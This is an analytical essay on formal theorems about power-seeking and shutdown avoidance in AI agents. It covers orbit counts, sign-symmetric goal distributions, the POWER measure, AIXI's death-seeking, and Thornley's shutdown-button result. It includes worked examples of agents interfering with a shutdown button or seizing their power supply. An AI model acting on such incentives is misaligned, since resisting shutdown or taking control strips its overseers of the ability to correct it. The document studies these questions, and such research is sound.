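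The bound of one half requires much weaker assumptions than the orbit theorems. The options after staying on need not contain a copy of shutdown, and outcomes need not be interchangeable. The bound also holds at every discount rate, because an option's total value is a sum of rewards multiplied by discounted visits, so reversing every reward reverses that sum.

The bound therefore covers two earlier examples in which the orbit vote went to shutdown. In one, the agent got the fruit it aimed for only nine times in ten, and with utilities of 10, 9.5 and 0 it accepted shutdown under four of the six goals. Reversing those goals by negating each utility and adding 10 gives utilities of 0, 0.5 and 10. If shutdown has utility 0.5 and the fruits have 10 and 0, the agent stays on because it can expect 9 from aiming for the better fruit. It also stays on if shutdown has utility 0. It accepts shutdown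 only under the two reversed goals that give shutdown 10. Across the six original goals and their six reversals, six favor shutdown and six favor staying on.

The other example was the impatient agent, with γ below one half, which also accepted shutdown under four of the six goals because the fruits took an extra step to reach. The reversed utilities are −10, −5 and 0. We can't add 10 to them here, since the agent passes through a waiting state worth 0 on the way to a fruit, so we check the goals directly. An agent that gives shutdown −10 or −5 stays on, because it can reach a fruit worth 0. The agent accepts shutdown only under the two goals that give shutdown 0, because both fruits then have negative value. Across all twelve goals, the agent again accepts shutdown under six and avoids it under six.

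In both examples, most goals in one orbit favored shutdown. Including the reversed goals lowers that share to one half, which improves the result for staying on.

Permutation symmetry gives an exact fraction rather than a bound. If there are n other lasting outcomes and no ties, shutdown ranks first in 1/(n + 1) of the arrangements, so a patient agent accepts shutdown for that fraction of goals. Shutdown ranks last for another 1/(n + 1) and somewhere in between for the remaining (n − 1)/(n + 1).

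If an agent's goal ranks shutdown as neither the best nor the worst outcome, the agent will stay on, and it will also stay on if that goal is reversed. Such goals make up one third of the total when there are two alternatives to shutdown, half when there are three, and four fifths when there are nine. So the more outcomes an agent can reach by staying on, the less often reversing its goal changes whether it stays on.

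A sign-symmetric measure gives any single outcome at most one half, so the limit applies to settling on the cherry as well as to shutdown. The first move is different because accepting shutdown leaves the agent one outcome, whatever its goal, while staying on leaves two fruits, one of which can suit u while the other suits −u. If there were only one fruit and two ways of being shut down, say with the agent's memory kept or wiped, shutdown would be the better first move for four of the six goals, and also for four of the six reversed goals.

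### Why the values do not cancel either

A similar worry applies to POWER, which measures how much an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over goals. If an outcome is worth x to an agent with goal u, it is worth −x to an agent with goal −u, and the two values average to zero. If this holds for every outcome, it may seem that every state should have the same POWER, zero.

The averages cancel for any option the agent commits to in advance, but not when the agent knows its goal before choosing. If one goal assigns 5 to shutdown, 10 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, its exact reversal assigns −5, −10 and 0. Shutdown gives an agent with the first goal 5 and an agent with the reversed goal −5, for an average of 0. If they stay on, the first agent takes the cherry and gets 10, while the reversed agent takes the apple and gets 0, for an average of 5.

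That average is half the difference between the best and the worst fruit under u, and the same relation holds in general. Starting from the definition of POWER by Turner and colleagues, we can derive it for any bounded, sign-symmetric distribution of reward functions:

1. Reversing every reward reverses the total value of every option. The best option under the reversed rewards is therefore the worst option under the original ones.
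2. The largest of a set of negated numbers is minus the smallest of the originals: max(−x) = −min(x). So the best value attainable under −R is minus the worst value attainable under R.
3. Sign symmetry means that replacing R with −R throughout leaves the average best value unchanged. The average best value therefore equals the average of minus the worst value, and both equal half the average gap between best and worst.
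4. The agent receives the reward of its present state whichever option it chooses, so this reward drops out of the gap.

Putting these together gives

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/(2γ)) × E[best attainable value from s − worst attainable value from s].

The boundedness condition only ensures that the averages exist. The formula does not appear in this form in the definition, but it adds no assumption beyond sign symmetry.

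At shutdown the agent has only one option, so its best and worst values are equal and the state's POWER is 0. In any other state the best value cannot be lower than the worst, so no state has negative POWER. A state has positive POWER whenever the agent's options differ in value for a set of goals with positive probability. Under a bounded sign-symmetric distribution, shutdown therefore has the lowest possible POWER at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

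To check this, suppose each state's reward is independent and uniform between −1 and 1. In the waiting state of the fruit example, the agent can settle in either of two lasting outcomes from the next step onwards. The higher of the two rewards averages 1/3 and the lower averages −1/3, so the gap per step is 2/3, and half of that is 1/3. With three lasting outcomes, the highest and lowest rewards average 1/2 and −1/2, which gives a POWER of 1/2.

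These values match those Turner and colleagues computed for rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling that range to run from −1 to 1 turns a reward of x into 2x − 1, so their value of 1/2 for shutdown becomes 0, and their value of 2/3 for a choice between two outcomes becomes 1/3.

The formula also applies to the left-hand pair of states, where the agent can stay in the first state but can visit the second only every other step. With rewards between −1 and 1, the POWER of the first state is 1/(3(1 + γ)), which falls from 1/3 for a very impatient agent to 1/6 for a perfectly patient one. The agent can act on a preference for the second state only half the time, so its choice produces half the gap in the patient case.

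Sign symmetry also rules out the earlier case, where shutdown had the highest POWER because the only goal in the distribution rewarded it. If we add the reverse of that goal with equal weight, shutdown is worth 1 to one agent and −1 to the other, so its POWER is 0. The starting state, where the agent can still choose between shutdown and something worth 0, has a POWER of 1/2, which is higher than that of either outcome even though both goals are only about shutdown.

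A state can have low POWER and still be chosen as often as the alternative. With the unreliable fruit, six of the twelve goals favour each first move, yet averaged over all twelve, an agent that stays on can expect about 2.7 more utility than one that accepts shutdown. Several of the goals that favour shutdown do so by a narrow margin, such as 9.5 against 9, while those that favour staying on do so by at least 8.5. The size of these margins affects POWER, which is an average over goals, but not the number of goals that favour each move.

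### Where the cancellation succeeds

Sign symmetry guarantees only that shutdown is strictly best for at most half of all goals. In some decisions it is strictly best for exactly half, and the cancellation argument gives the right answer in those cases.

In the simplest case, the agent has one alternative to shutdown and no later choice. If staying on leads only to the cherry, then every goal without a tie ranks shutdown either first or last. Reversing a goal reverses its ranking, so under any sign-symmetric measure, each move is best for exactly half of these goals. Staying on leaves the agent no more outcomes to choose from than accepting shutdown does. This fits Gallow's conclusion that we should not give better than even odds that agents with randomly selected desires will make choices that promote their own survival, although they are biased towards choices that leave more choices open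 later.

The even split holds only if staying on rules out the outcomes that shutdown would produce. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent that faces survival or death. After death, its only strategy is to do nothing, which produces one probability distribution over outcomes. With some idealisation, Tarsney supposes that the agent could produce the same distribution by surviving and doing nothing. Survival would then give the agent every option that death does, and usually more.

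His first proposition covers choices like this, where one move makes available everything the other does and more. In such choices, an agent with random final goals is strictly more likely to choose the move that offers more. By "random" he means that the distribution over utility functions is unchanged by permuting outcomes, gives some weight to every region of possible utility functions, and gives zero weight to functions that value all outcomes equally. When two moves are equally good, the agent picks between them at random.

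No goal, reversed or not, makes survival the worse choice here. The same is true in the earlier version of the fruit example where the agent can switch itself off later at no cost. With only one fruit in that version, half of all goals favour the cherry, and under those the agent stays on. The other half favour shutdown, but the agent is indifferent between shutting down now and later, so it stays on half the time. Overall, it stays on with probability 3/4, or 5/6 with two fruits. If the first move were final, these probabilities would be 1/2 and 2/3.

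The orbit theorems let shutdown take any of the available utilities, but someone might think that being off is neutral for every agent and should always be worth 0. Suppose it is, and suppose the n alternatives have independent values, each equally likely to be positive or negative and never exactly 0. Then shutdown is best only if all n alternatives are negative, which has probability (1/2)^n.

With n ≥ 2 alternatives, the 1/2^n chance that shutdown is best is lower than the 1/(n + 1) that permutation symmetry gives. Shutdown's value is fixed at 0, so it can never have the exceptionally high value that an outcome usually needs to beat many others. But this result assumes that the alternatives' values are independent. If the alternatives are either all better than shutdown or all worse, with equal probability, then shutdown is best half the time, however many alternatives there are.

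| Other outcomes | Shutdown best: all utilities permuted | Shutdown best: fixed at 0, others independent | Shutdown best: fixed at 0, others all share a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |

The last column shows that sign symmetry alone can never give a better bound than one half. AIXI, a well-known formal model of an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment, behaves in exactly the way that column shows. It predicts what it will perceive next using probabilities that may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, which here means that it perceives nothing further and takes no more actions.

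For an agent that maximizes expected reward, death in the sense of perceiving nothing further is provably equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to assign death that value, because the agent adds nothing to its total reward after it dies.

Martin and colleagues then ask when a version of the agent that knows its true environment will take an action that leads to certain death. It will avoid every such action if rewards are bounded and never negative and at least one action has a nonzero value, but it will take one as soon as it can if all rewards are negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later paper on utility functions for AIXI, lists this suicidal behaviour among the consequences of treating the missing probability as a chance of death.

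The result is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally changes nothing. Suppose two ways of staying alive give rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 per step, while death gives 0. The agent prefers both to death. Subtracting 1 from the rewards for staying alive makes them −0.8 and −0.1, but death still gives 0 and is now the best option. If death had an explicit reward that also fell to −1, the agent would still avoid it. Martin and colleagues say that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of the agent's drive to preserve itself.

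Reversing a goal in this model has the same effect as moving the reward range. A goal with rewards between 0 and 1 becomes one with rewards between −1 and 0. Apart from rewards of exactly 0, every agent that avoids death has a reversed counterpart that seeks it. If goals and their reversals have equal weight, exactly half favour death, even with a million ways of staying alive. No goal ranks death in the middle, so m is zero and the original cancellation argument holds.

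The orbit theorems avoid this conclusion because they swap shutdown's utility with the utilities of other outcomes. If a goal assigns 0 to shutdown and a negative reward to everything else, its orbit also contains goals that assign 0 to a fruit and a negative reward to shutdown. Agents with those goals stay on. Anyone who insists that shutdown is worth 0 to every possible agent will reject these variants. Both sides can accept all the calculations and still disagree about which goals to count.

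Ties cause a different problem when a goal is about a single outcome. An agent that assigns 1 to one of three outcomes and 0 to the other two accepts shutdown only if shutdown is the outcome it values, so two of the three possible goals favor staying on.

Each reversed goal gives −1 to one outcome and 0 to the others, so the agent cares only about avoiding that outcome. These goals lead to the same choices as the variants of (10, 10, 0) counted earlier. The agent now strictly prefers avoiding shutdown under one of the three goals and strictly prefers shutdown under none. It is indifferent under the other two, which penalize a fruit.

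Still, no goal in the orbit strictly favours shutdown and one strictly favours staying on, so the theorem by Turner and Tadepalli holds, since one is at least twice zero. But the share of goals that strictly favour staying on has fallen from two thirds of the orbit to one third. With n alternatives to shutdown, it falls from n/(n + 1) to 1/(n + 1). An agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome usually has no strict reason either to stay on or to accept shutdown.

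What such agents do depends on how they break ties. Suppose there are nine alternatives to shutdown and the penalty is equally likely to fall on any of the ten outcomes:

- An agent that picks at random among all the equally good outcomes stays on with probability 90%, because shutdown is only one of the nine outcomes without a penalty whenever there is a tie.
- An agent that first picks at random between its two moves stays on with probability 55%, because every tie between the moves becomes an even chance.
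- An agent that accepts shutdown whenever it is no worse than the alternatives stays on with probability 10%, which is the chance that shutdown is the penalised outcome.

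## Whether avoiding power loss or shutdown is a separate tendency

Reversing every final goal does not remove the tendency to stay on, but this does not settle whether seeking power, avoiding a loss of power, and avoiding shutdown are separate tendencies. We can describe the same agent in any of these ways. The three descriptions coincide in a choice between two moves, so they can differ only in more complex cases.

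### The case for restatement

The argument that there is only one tendency has four steps, arranged here for this reference:

1. Power-seeking is a comparison between two actions. Turner and colleagues define action a as seeking more POWER than action b when the states that follow a have, on average, at least as much POWER as the states that follow b.
2. We can read any comparison from either end. If a leads to more POWER than b, then b leads to less POWER than a. "Action a seeks power relative to b" and "action b gives up power relative to a" express the same inequality.
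3. We can also turn round a claim about most goals without changing its truth.
4. Shutdown has less POWER than the alternative for most distributions over goals, at least in the environments that the theorems cover. Avoiding shutdown is therefore one case of preferring more POWER to less.

The third step uses a lemma by Turner and Tadepalli about two scores, f and g, that each assign a number to every goal. If f is at least as high as g for most goals, with odds of n to 1, then −g is at least as high as −f for most goals, with the same odds. This is because f is greater than g exactly when −g is greater than −f, so both comparisons count the same variants.

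In the fruit example, let f be the best utility the agent can get by staying on and g the utility of shutdown. Under four of the six goals f is higher, and under the other two g is higher. If we call −f and −g the shortfalls of the two moves, shutdown has the larger shortfall under the same four goals. This negates only the scores we use to compare moves, whereas replacing u with −u would change the agents' goals.

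The lemma is simple, but it shows that "most goals favour avoiding power loss" and "most goals favour seeking power" are equally strong claims, as long as both refer to the same pair of moves.

The informal argument has the same structure. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reconstructs it as a chain from "self-preservation would help with a wide range of goals" to "agents are likely to pursue self-preservation" to "agents are likely to avoid shutdown", and he treats avoiding shutdown as a special case of self-preservation. The argument for shutdown avoidance therefore has every weakness of the argument for self-preservation, including the gap between what would help with a goal and what an agent will pursue. If an agent's other goals, such as respect for human preferences, outweigh its survival, we have no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown either.

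### What counts as a loss

The definition compares actions with each other, but losing power usually means having less than before, and that comparison can give a different answer. The table applies the POWER formula to the fruit example for a fully patient agent, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The figure for the starting state was calculated for this report.

| State | Lasting outcomes within reach | POWER |
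|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3/4 |
| Waiting state | 2 | 2/3 |
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cherry | 1 | 1/2 |

Staying on counts as power-seeking relative to shutdown because it leaves the agent with POWER of 2/3 rather than 1/2. But an agent that stays on has less POWER than it started with, because it can no longer choose shutdown. Taking the cherry lowers its POWER further, to the level of an agent that is off. An agent that refused every move that lowered its POWER could not make either first move, so it would never eat a fruit.

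So the theorems don't support a tendency to avoid losing power, when the loss is measured against the agent's present position. All six goals lead the agent to give up power sooner or later, because it has to give up options to get what it wants. Turner made a similar observation in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He described an environment shaped like a regular tree, where the agent always moves forward and every step closes off some branches. The agent can't avoid losing options there, but some moves may close off fewer than others.

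Whether a move loses power can also depend on what the agent knows how to do. Turner and colleagues give an example with an astronomically large number of actions. If the agent goes left, half of its next actions lead to one end state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third end state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. A perfect planner can reach three end states on the right and only two on the left, so it gives up POWER by going left. An agent that has learned by trial and error will almost certainly never have found the two rare actions. It can use two end states on the left but only one on the right, so it loses power by going right. With uniform rewards, the perfect planner compares 2/3 on the left with 3/4 on the right, while the learner compares 2/3 with 1/2 (values calculated here from the layout).

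Tarsney concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. Suppose one option keeps only the fruits within reach and another keeps only the vegetables. Unless we know how much goals differ over fruits and over vegetables, we have no reason to say that either option gives the agent more power. We then can't describe choosing one over the other as seeking power or as avoiding its loss.

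### Avoiding the worst move and choosing the best

When an agent has three or more moves, avoiding shutdown rules out one move, while maximizing power selects one. In another example made for this reference, an agent at a junction has three one-way moves. It can shut down, enter a small room with two lasting outcomes, or enter a large room with three. The agent is fully patient, and its goal gives each of the six outcomes, including shutdown, a different utility. We can assign the six utilities to the outcomes in 720 ways.

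| Comparison | Arrangements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Small room better than shutdown | 480 | 2/3 |
| Large room better than small room | 432 | 3/5 |
| Large room better than shutdown | 540 | 3/4 |
| Large room better than small room, and small room better than shutdown | 240 | 1/3 |

Each pairwise comparison has a clear majority, but only a third of the goals fit the full ranking, because some goals that rank the large room above the small one do not rank the small room above shutdown. The majorities that Turner and colleagues prove for POWER have the same limit. The table is an example, since with a single known goal, a state's POWER for a patient agent is the best utility the agent can reach from there.

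This limits how far we can chain claims about "most" goals. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a restricted form of transitivity. Given a majority for f over g, we may replace f with a score that is never lower for any goal, or g with one that is never higher. Their result does not let us combine a majority for f over g with a majority for g over h to conclude that there is a majority for f over h.

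The agents' choices show that avoiding the least powerful move is different from taking the most powerful one. The highest utility is equally likely to fall on any of the six outcomes, so 600 of the 720 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, 360 by entering the large room and 240 by entering the small one. If we add a second small room with two more outcomes, seven eighths of goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, but only three eighths lead it to the large room.

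The agents that enter a small room avoid shutdown without maximizing power. If the convergent goal on our list is "get as much power as possible", their avoidance doesn't follow from it, and shutdown avoidance is a weaker and more widespread tendency. But the goal that matches "avoid shutdown" is "stay on", and they all stay on. Entering the small room also seeks power relative to shutdown, even though it gives up power relative to entering the large room. Avoiding shutdown is therefore separate from maximizing power, but not from preferring a move that gives more power than shutdown does.

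### Keeping and gaining

For an agent that cares only about the final result, keeping resources and acquiring more of them are different motives only if the two situations differ in some other way, though people often treat them as different. Suppose such an agent has 10 units of a resource, each worth 1 to it. In one situation, it can act to gain 2 more units. In another, it will lose 2 units unless it acts.

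| Assumption | Act to gain 2? | Act to prevent a loss of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting is free | yes, 12 against 10 | yes, 10 against 8 |
| Acting costs 1 in both cases | yes, 11 against 10 | yes, 9 against 8 |
| Acting costs 3 in both cases | no, 9 against 10 | no, 7 against 8 |
| Gaining costs 3, preventing costs 1 | no, 9 against 10 | yes, 9 against 8 |
| Acting costs 3, and losses below 10 count double | no, 9 against 10 | yes, 7 against 6 |

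In the first three rows the agent treats the gain and the loss alike, because each makes a difference of 2. The fourth row separates them by making acquisition harder than defence. This may often be realistic, for instance if other agents put more effort into protecting their own resources than into taking the agent's. But the agent in that row still has one motive, and it would acquire resources as well if doing so became easy enough. A risk of losing its existing 10 units in the attempt would also count against acquisition. Diminishing returns can separate the two cases too, since the next 2 units the agent could gain are then worth less than the last 2 it already has. But this matters only if acting has some drawback, because otherwise the agent takes any extra value available.

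The last row is different because it changes the agent's values. The agent compares its holdings with a reference point of 10 and gives double weight to any shortfall. Its choice depends on where that point lies. If the reference point is instead 12, holding 10 units counts as a shortfall of 2 and is worth only 8 to the agent. Paying 3 to reach 12 gives it a net value of 9, so it acquires the extra units, whereas with a reference point of 10 it would keep what it has, given the same holdings and offer.

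Designers can also add a reference point on purpose, as in attainable utility preservation, a method Turner explained in the AXRP interview. The designer gives the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and subtracts a penalty for changing its ability to achieve other goals, compared with doing nothing. In the first experiments, those other goals were randomly generated reward functions. One test let the agent reach its target either by shoving a box irreversibly into a corner or by taking a slightly longer path around it. The penalty favours the longer path. It applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so this agent has reason to keep its power roughly unchanged.

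The host, Daniel Filan, gave an example of how much the baseline matters. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. At every step, one version of the method takes as its baseline what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Once the door is open, the vase breaks under that baseline, so closing the door counts as gaining an ability and incurs a penalty. If the baseline were instead a world in which the agent had never acted, closing the door would count as preventing a loss.

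Filan also suggested that maintaining one's current level of power might be a better default policy in the real world than maximizing it, since maximizing would mean accumulating resources. Turner found this plausible, but thought both policies would make the agent interfere with a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a bin, because letting the sushi fall would remove options. The two policies recommend the same thing when the only possible change is a loss, but differ when there is something to acquire.

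### When most goals favour giving up power

Seeking power or avoiding its loss is not always what most goals favour. In Turner and colleagues' detour example, moving north leads to more POWER than moving north-east, but is better for only a third of goals.

A simple layout constructed for this reference gives the same numbers. If the agent moves north-east, it can then settle in A or B. If it moves north, it can then settle in C or continue to the north-east position and go on to A or B. The intermediate positions give no reward. Moving north therefore keeps all three outcomes available, and the highest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. Moving north-east keeps only two available, which lowers the average to 2/3.

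If C is best, the agent has to go north. If A or B is best, it can take either route, but going north takes an extra step. Each outcome is best for a third of goals, so two thirds of goals favour going north-east, which gives up access to C. This saves the agent very little, because one step of delay barely matters to a patient agent and doesn't matter at all to one that cares only about average reward. An agent that ranks C first would lose much more by going north-east. POWER reflects the size of these gains and losses, while the vote gives a one-step saving the same weight as losing the best outcome. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and something like a median.

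They also show that this result doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. North leads to at least as much POWER for most variants of every bounded distribution, yet it still isn't the better move for most goals. So even if an action generally leads to more POWER, it doesn't follow that agents will generally choose it.

The example doesn't support the view that avoiding power loss is a separate tendency, because agents that go north-east fail both to seek power and to avoid losing it in the same move. It shows that the best move for most goals may neither gain power nor preserve it. Shutdown avoids this problem, because the detour arises only when the two moves can lead to some of the same outcomes. No route to a fruit passes through a terminal state, so accepting shutdown never gets an agent to another outcome sooner.

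### Most goals avoid every single outcome

Turner and colleagues derive shutdown avoidance from a corollary that applies equally to any other state in which the agent can settle. In the fruit example, two thirds of the goals lead the agent to end up with something other than the cherry, and two thirds with something other than the apple. The same share lead it to avoid shutdown.

Most goals avoid any given outcome because there are several outcomes and an agent can settle on only one. If this were enough to make an outcome a convergent anti-goal, we would have to list "avoid settling on the cherry" beside "avoid shutdown", along with an entry for every other outcome. No agent could comply with the whole list, since it has to end up somewhere. With ten outcomes, each goal would violate exactly one of the ten entries.

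Because shutdown is irreversible, a tendency not to end up there restricts an agent's behaviour more than a tendency not to end up in a state it can leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most goals lead it to stay somewhere else in the long run, but it may cross the centre on the way. It can't pass through a terminal state such as shutdown, so if its goal leads it to end up elsewhere, its next move can't be into that state.

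Reversible moves also have little effect on POWER when the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. With uniform rewards, the gap between the waiting state and shutdown is 1/6 at every discount rate. This gap doesn't shrink with patience because the agent can't recover from a terminal state, whereas a patient agent loses little from a setback it can undo at once.

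The same reasoning applies to shutdown in practice only to the extent that shutdown is terminal, which depends on what happens afterwards. If the operators were certain to restart the agent later with its goal intact, being off would delay it, and the corollary would no longer imply that it should avoid being switched off.

Other outcomes can be irreversible too. Turner and colleagues expect an optimal agent in a room with a vase to tend not to break it straight away, since that would strictly reduce its options. In the fruit example, the cherry is as final as shutdown and has the same POWER, but shutdown is offered earlier. Accepting shutdown at the first move gives up two other outcomes, whereas taking the cherry at the second gives up only the apple, and the six goals split evenly between cherry and apple. If we swap shutdown and the cherry, so that the agent must either take the cherry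 at once or wait and then choose between the apple and shutdown, four of the six goals favour waiting. The tendency is to avoid committing early and irreversibly to a single outcome, and shutdown is a common example because an agent can often be switched off before it has finished anything.

### Being stopped as a cost of its own

Someone might still argue, without counting outcomes, that being stopped or overridden harms an agent whatever its goal. In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, Clark (2026) argues that the prospect of human override lowers the expected attainment of any goal that requires the agent to keep operating, provided the agent expects no useful correction from the override. Clark concedes that this is nearly true by definition and that the incentive is the one Omohundro and Bostrom described, under a new name.

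The claim needs no measure over goals because it covers only goals that meet its conditions. In the fruit example, the four goals that favour staying on meet them, and the two that rank shutdown first do not. Stopping the agent would hinder every goal that meets the conditions. The argument does not show how common such goals are, which the orbit counts were meant to establish. An override that changes the agent's goal without switching it off is a different harm, but Bostrom's list already included protecting one's goals from change as a separate entry.

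A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, helps show what a distinct drawback would look like. In the theorem, an agent can raise or lower the probability that someone presses a shutdown button. Thornley's assumptions include standard conditions on consistent preference and that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

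We can put a price on this with a short derivation, made for this reference. Let U be the agent's expected utility if nobody presses the button, and P its expected utility if somebody does. Lowering the probability of a press from g to f is worth

(g − f)(U − P).

If g is 0.5, f is 0.1, U is 10 and P is 5, the agent should accept a loss of up to 2 to interfere. If U and P are equal, it should accept no loss. The expected loss from being overridden is U − P multiplied by the probability of an override. Being stopped adds no further loss in itself, so adding "avoid override" to a list that already includes the agent's reasons for staying on would count U − P twice.

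A separate aversion to shutdown would subtract an additional amount, k, from the agent's utility whenever it shuts down, whatever else it achieves. The agent would then give up as much as (g − f)(U − P + k) to stay on. With k = 3 and U equal to P, it would give up as much as 1.2 even though nothing else it wants depends on staying on. This case passes the test for a separate anti-goal, since the avoidance doesn't follow from any use the agent has for its continued operation. But because k is part of the agent's utility function, avoiding shutdown is part of a final goal, not an instrumental one.

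*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way a learning agent could come to treat self-preservation as an end. The agent confuses reward, which marks what is good in itself, with value, which also covers steps that lead to something good. In the paper's example, a human wants the agent to shut down, so steps towards shutdown are useful. If the agent treats those steps as rewarding in themselves, it may do best by staying on and collecting that reward indefinitely, thereby avoiding the shutdown that made the steps valuable. This mechanism depends on an error in how the agent learns its goal, so counting possible utility functions cannot show how common it is.

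## Agents whose final goal is shutdown or powerlessness

An agent can value shutdown, or a lack of power, for its own sake. For such an agent, the reversed aim of sense (b), "avoid power", may be the right one. Goals like this are easy to construct, but that does not settle how common they are or whether they lead an agent to avoid power.

### Existence and prevalence

Pairing each goal that favours staying on with a different goal that favours shutdown does not show that goals of the second kind are at least as common. Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 10. Adding 20 to the utility of shutdown turns any goal into one that favours shutdown, so in the fruit example (5, 10, 0) becomes (25, 10, 0). Different goals stay different, so every goal that favours staying on has its own partner that favours shutdown. But we could add the 20 to the cherry instead, and "show" in the same way that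 goals favouring the cherry are at least as common as all the others. The bonus also moves each goal into a new orbit, where the usual count applies. Of the six arrangements of 25, 10 and 0, four favour staying on. (The pairing argument and this reply are this reference's own.)

For "avoid power" to be convergent in the orbit sense, at least as many goals in every orbit would have to favor shutdown as favor staying on. Turner and colleagues rule out this converse claim when staying on offers a copy of shutdown and another non-dominated option. Their result is modest on its own, because a single orbit in which more goals favor staying on would make the claim false.

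Turner and Tadepalli's proof of odds of at least two to one for two fruits is more informative. If even one goal strictly favours shutdown, the goals in its orbit that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour it, so it is false that most goals favour shutdown.

Bostrom explicitly lists exceptions to the protection of final goals, but none to self-preservation. An agent might, for example, adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or delete part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is worth.

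Some of his other examples are closer to giving up power. An agent with reliable expert advice may prefer to be less intelligent itself if intelligence takes a lot of resources. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent's final value might also require it to avoid some technology.

### No outcome is bad for most goals in itself

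Most goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, but this doesn't mean that most goals rank shutdown below any particular fruit. The cancellation argument fails for the agent's first move, but it works for a fixed pair of outcomes (an application made for this reference). If the measure over goals is sign-symmetric and gives ties zero weight, then for any two outcomes X and Y, exactly half of all goals prefer X to Y, because reversing a goal reverses its ranking of the two.

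The result also covers gambles whose probabilities are fixed in advance. Negating the agent's utility function reverses the sign of the difference between two expected utilities, just as it does for two utilities. The result therefore applies to any two plans that don't depend on the agent's goal.

The table compares shutdown with four alternatives under the six goals of the fruit example.

| Alternative to shutdown | Goals that prefer shutdown | Goals that prefer the alternative | Indifferent goals |
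|---|---|---|---|
| The cherry | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The apple | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A fruit picked by a fair coin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The fruit the agent likes better | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Only the last row has a majority. The coin and the agent pick from the same two fruits, but the agent's pick depends on its goal, so reversing the goal changes which fruit it gets. The half-and-half result therefore no longer applies.

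So under a sign-symmetric measure, no outcome can be worse in itself than a fixed alternative under most goals. If most agents avoid the outcome, it must be because of how it affects their later options. The same applies to power. Suppose two end states differ only in that the agent owns a huge stock of resources in one of them, which it will never be able to use. The state with the stock ranks higher under half of all goals and lower under the other half.

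People may be an exception, since their goals are not a sign-symmetric sample. Bostrom notes that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that artificial agents need not.

### Three ways of wanting to be off

An agent whose final goal favours shutdown may still have a use for power, depending on exactly what it wants, as a worked example made for this reference shows.

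The agent holds one unit of control while it is on and none while it is off. It has two plans:

- **Press now.** The agent presses its off switch and is off at the next step. There is a 30% chance that the operators restart it one step later and take the switch away, after which it stays on.
- **Secure first.** The agent spends two steps taking over its power supply and holds three units of control during that time. There is a 10% chance that the operators notice and take the switch away, which leaves the agent on with one unit. Otherwise it switches off after the two steps and nobody can restart it.

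| Final goal | Press now | Secure first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be off at the next step | succeeds with probability 1 | succeeds with probability 0 | press now |
| Be off for good | succeeds with probability 0.7 | succeeds with probability 0.9 | secure first |
| Never hold more than one unit of control | succeeds with probability 1 | succeeds with probability 0 | press now |
| Hold as little control as possible, added up over 100 steps | 29.7 units expected | 15.8 units expected | secure first |

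An agent that wants to be shut down as soon as possible has no use for power while it can reach its off switch. But if its operators lock the switch in a safe, the agent needs the means to open it.

An agent that wants to be off for good has a use for power even when it can switch itself off, because a restart would defeat its goal. It prefers to take control of the power supply first whenever the risk of being caught is lower than the risk of a restart. This plan seeks power by Turner and colleagues' definition, because an agent that controls the supply can still choose between staying on and being off for good, a choice it would lose by pressing the switch. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also applies to this agent, but only for a while. Its goal concerns the whole future, and staying on a little longer can make success more likely.

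This result depends on the restarted agent losing the switch. If it could press again after every restart, with the same 30% risk of a restart each time, it would eventually end up off for good with probability 1. It would then do better to keep pressing than to accept a 10% risk of losing the switch. An agent that also wants to spend less time on might still prefer to secure the supply.

An agent whose goal limits its power at every moment has no use for extra power, because exceeding the limit even briefly is a failure. But an agent that wants to minimize its total power over time may accept more power at first. The agent in the last row accepts three units for two steps to avoid a larger expected total later. Over a period of 30 steps or fewer, it would press the switch at once, because the preparation would not lower its expected total.

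Some goals that favour shutdown lead the agent to gain power first, so avoiding power serves an even smaller share of goals than shutdown does.

### Building an agent that wants to shut down

Shutdown goals may be rare among possible goals, but a designer who wants an agent with such a goal needs only one to exist. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down and placing obstacles in its way. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and the operators offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

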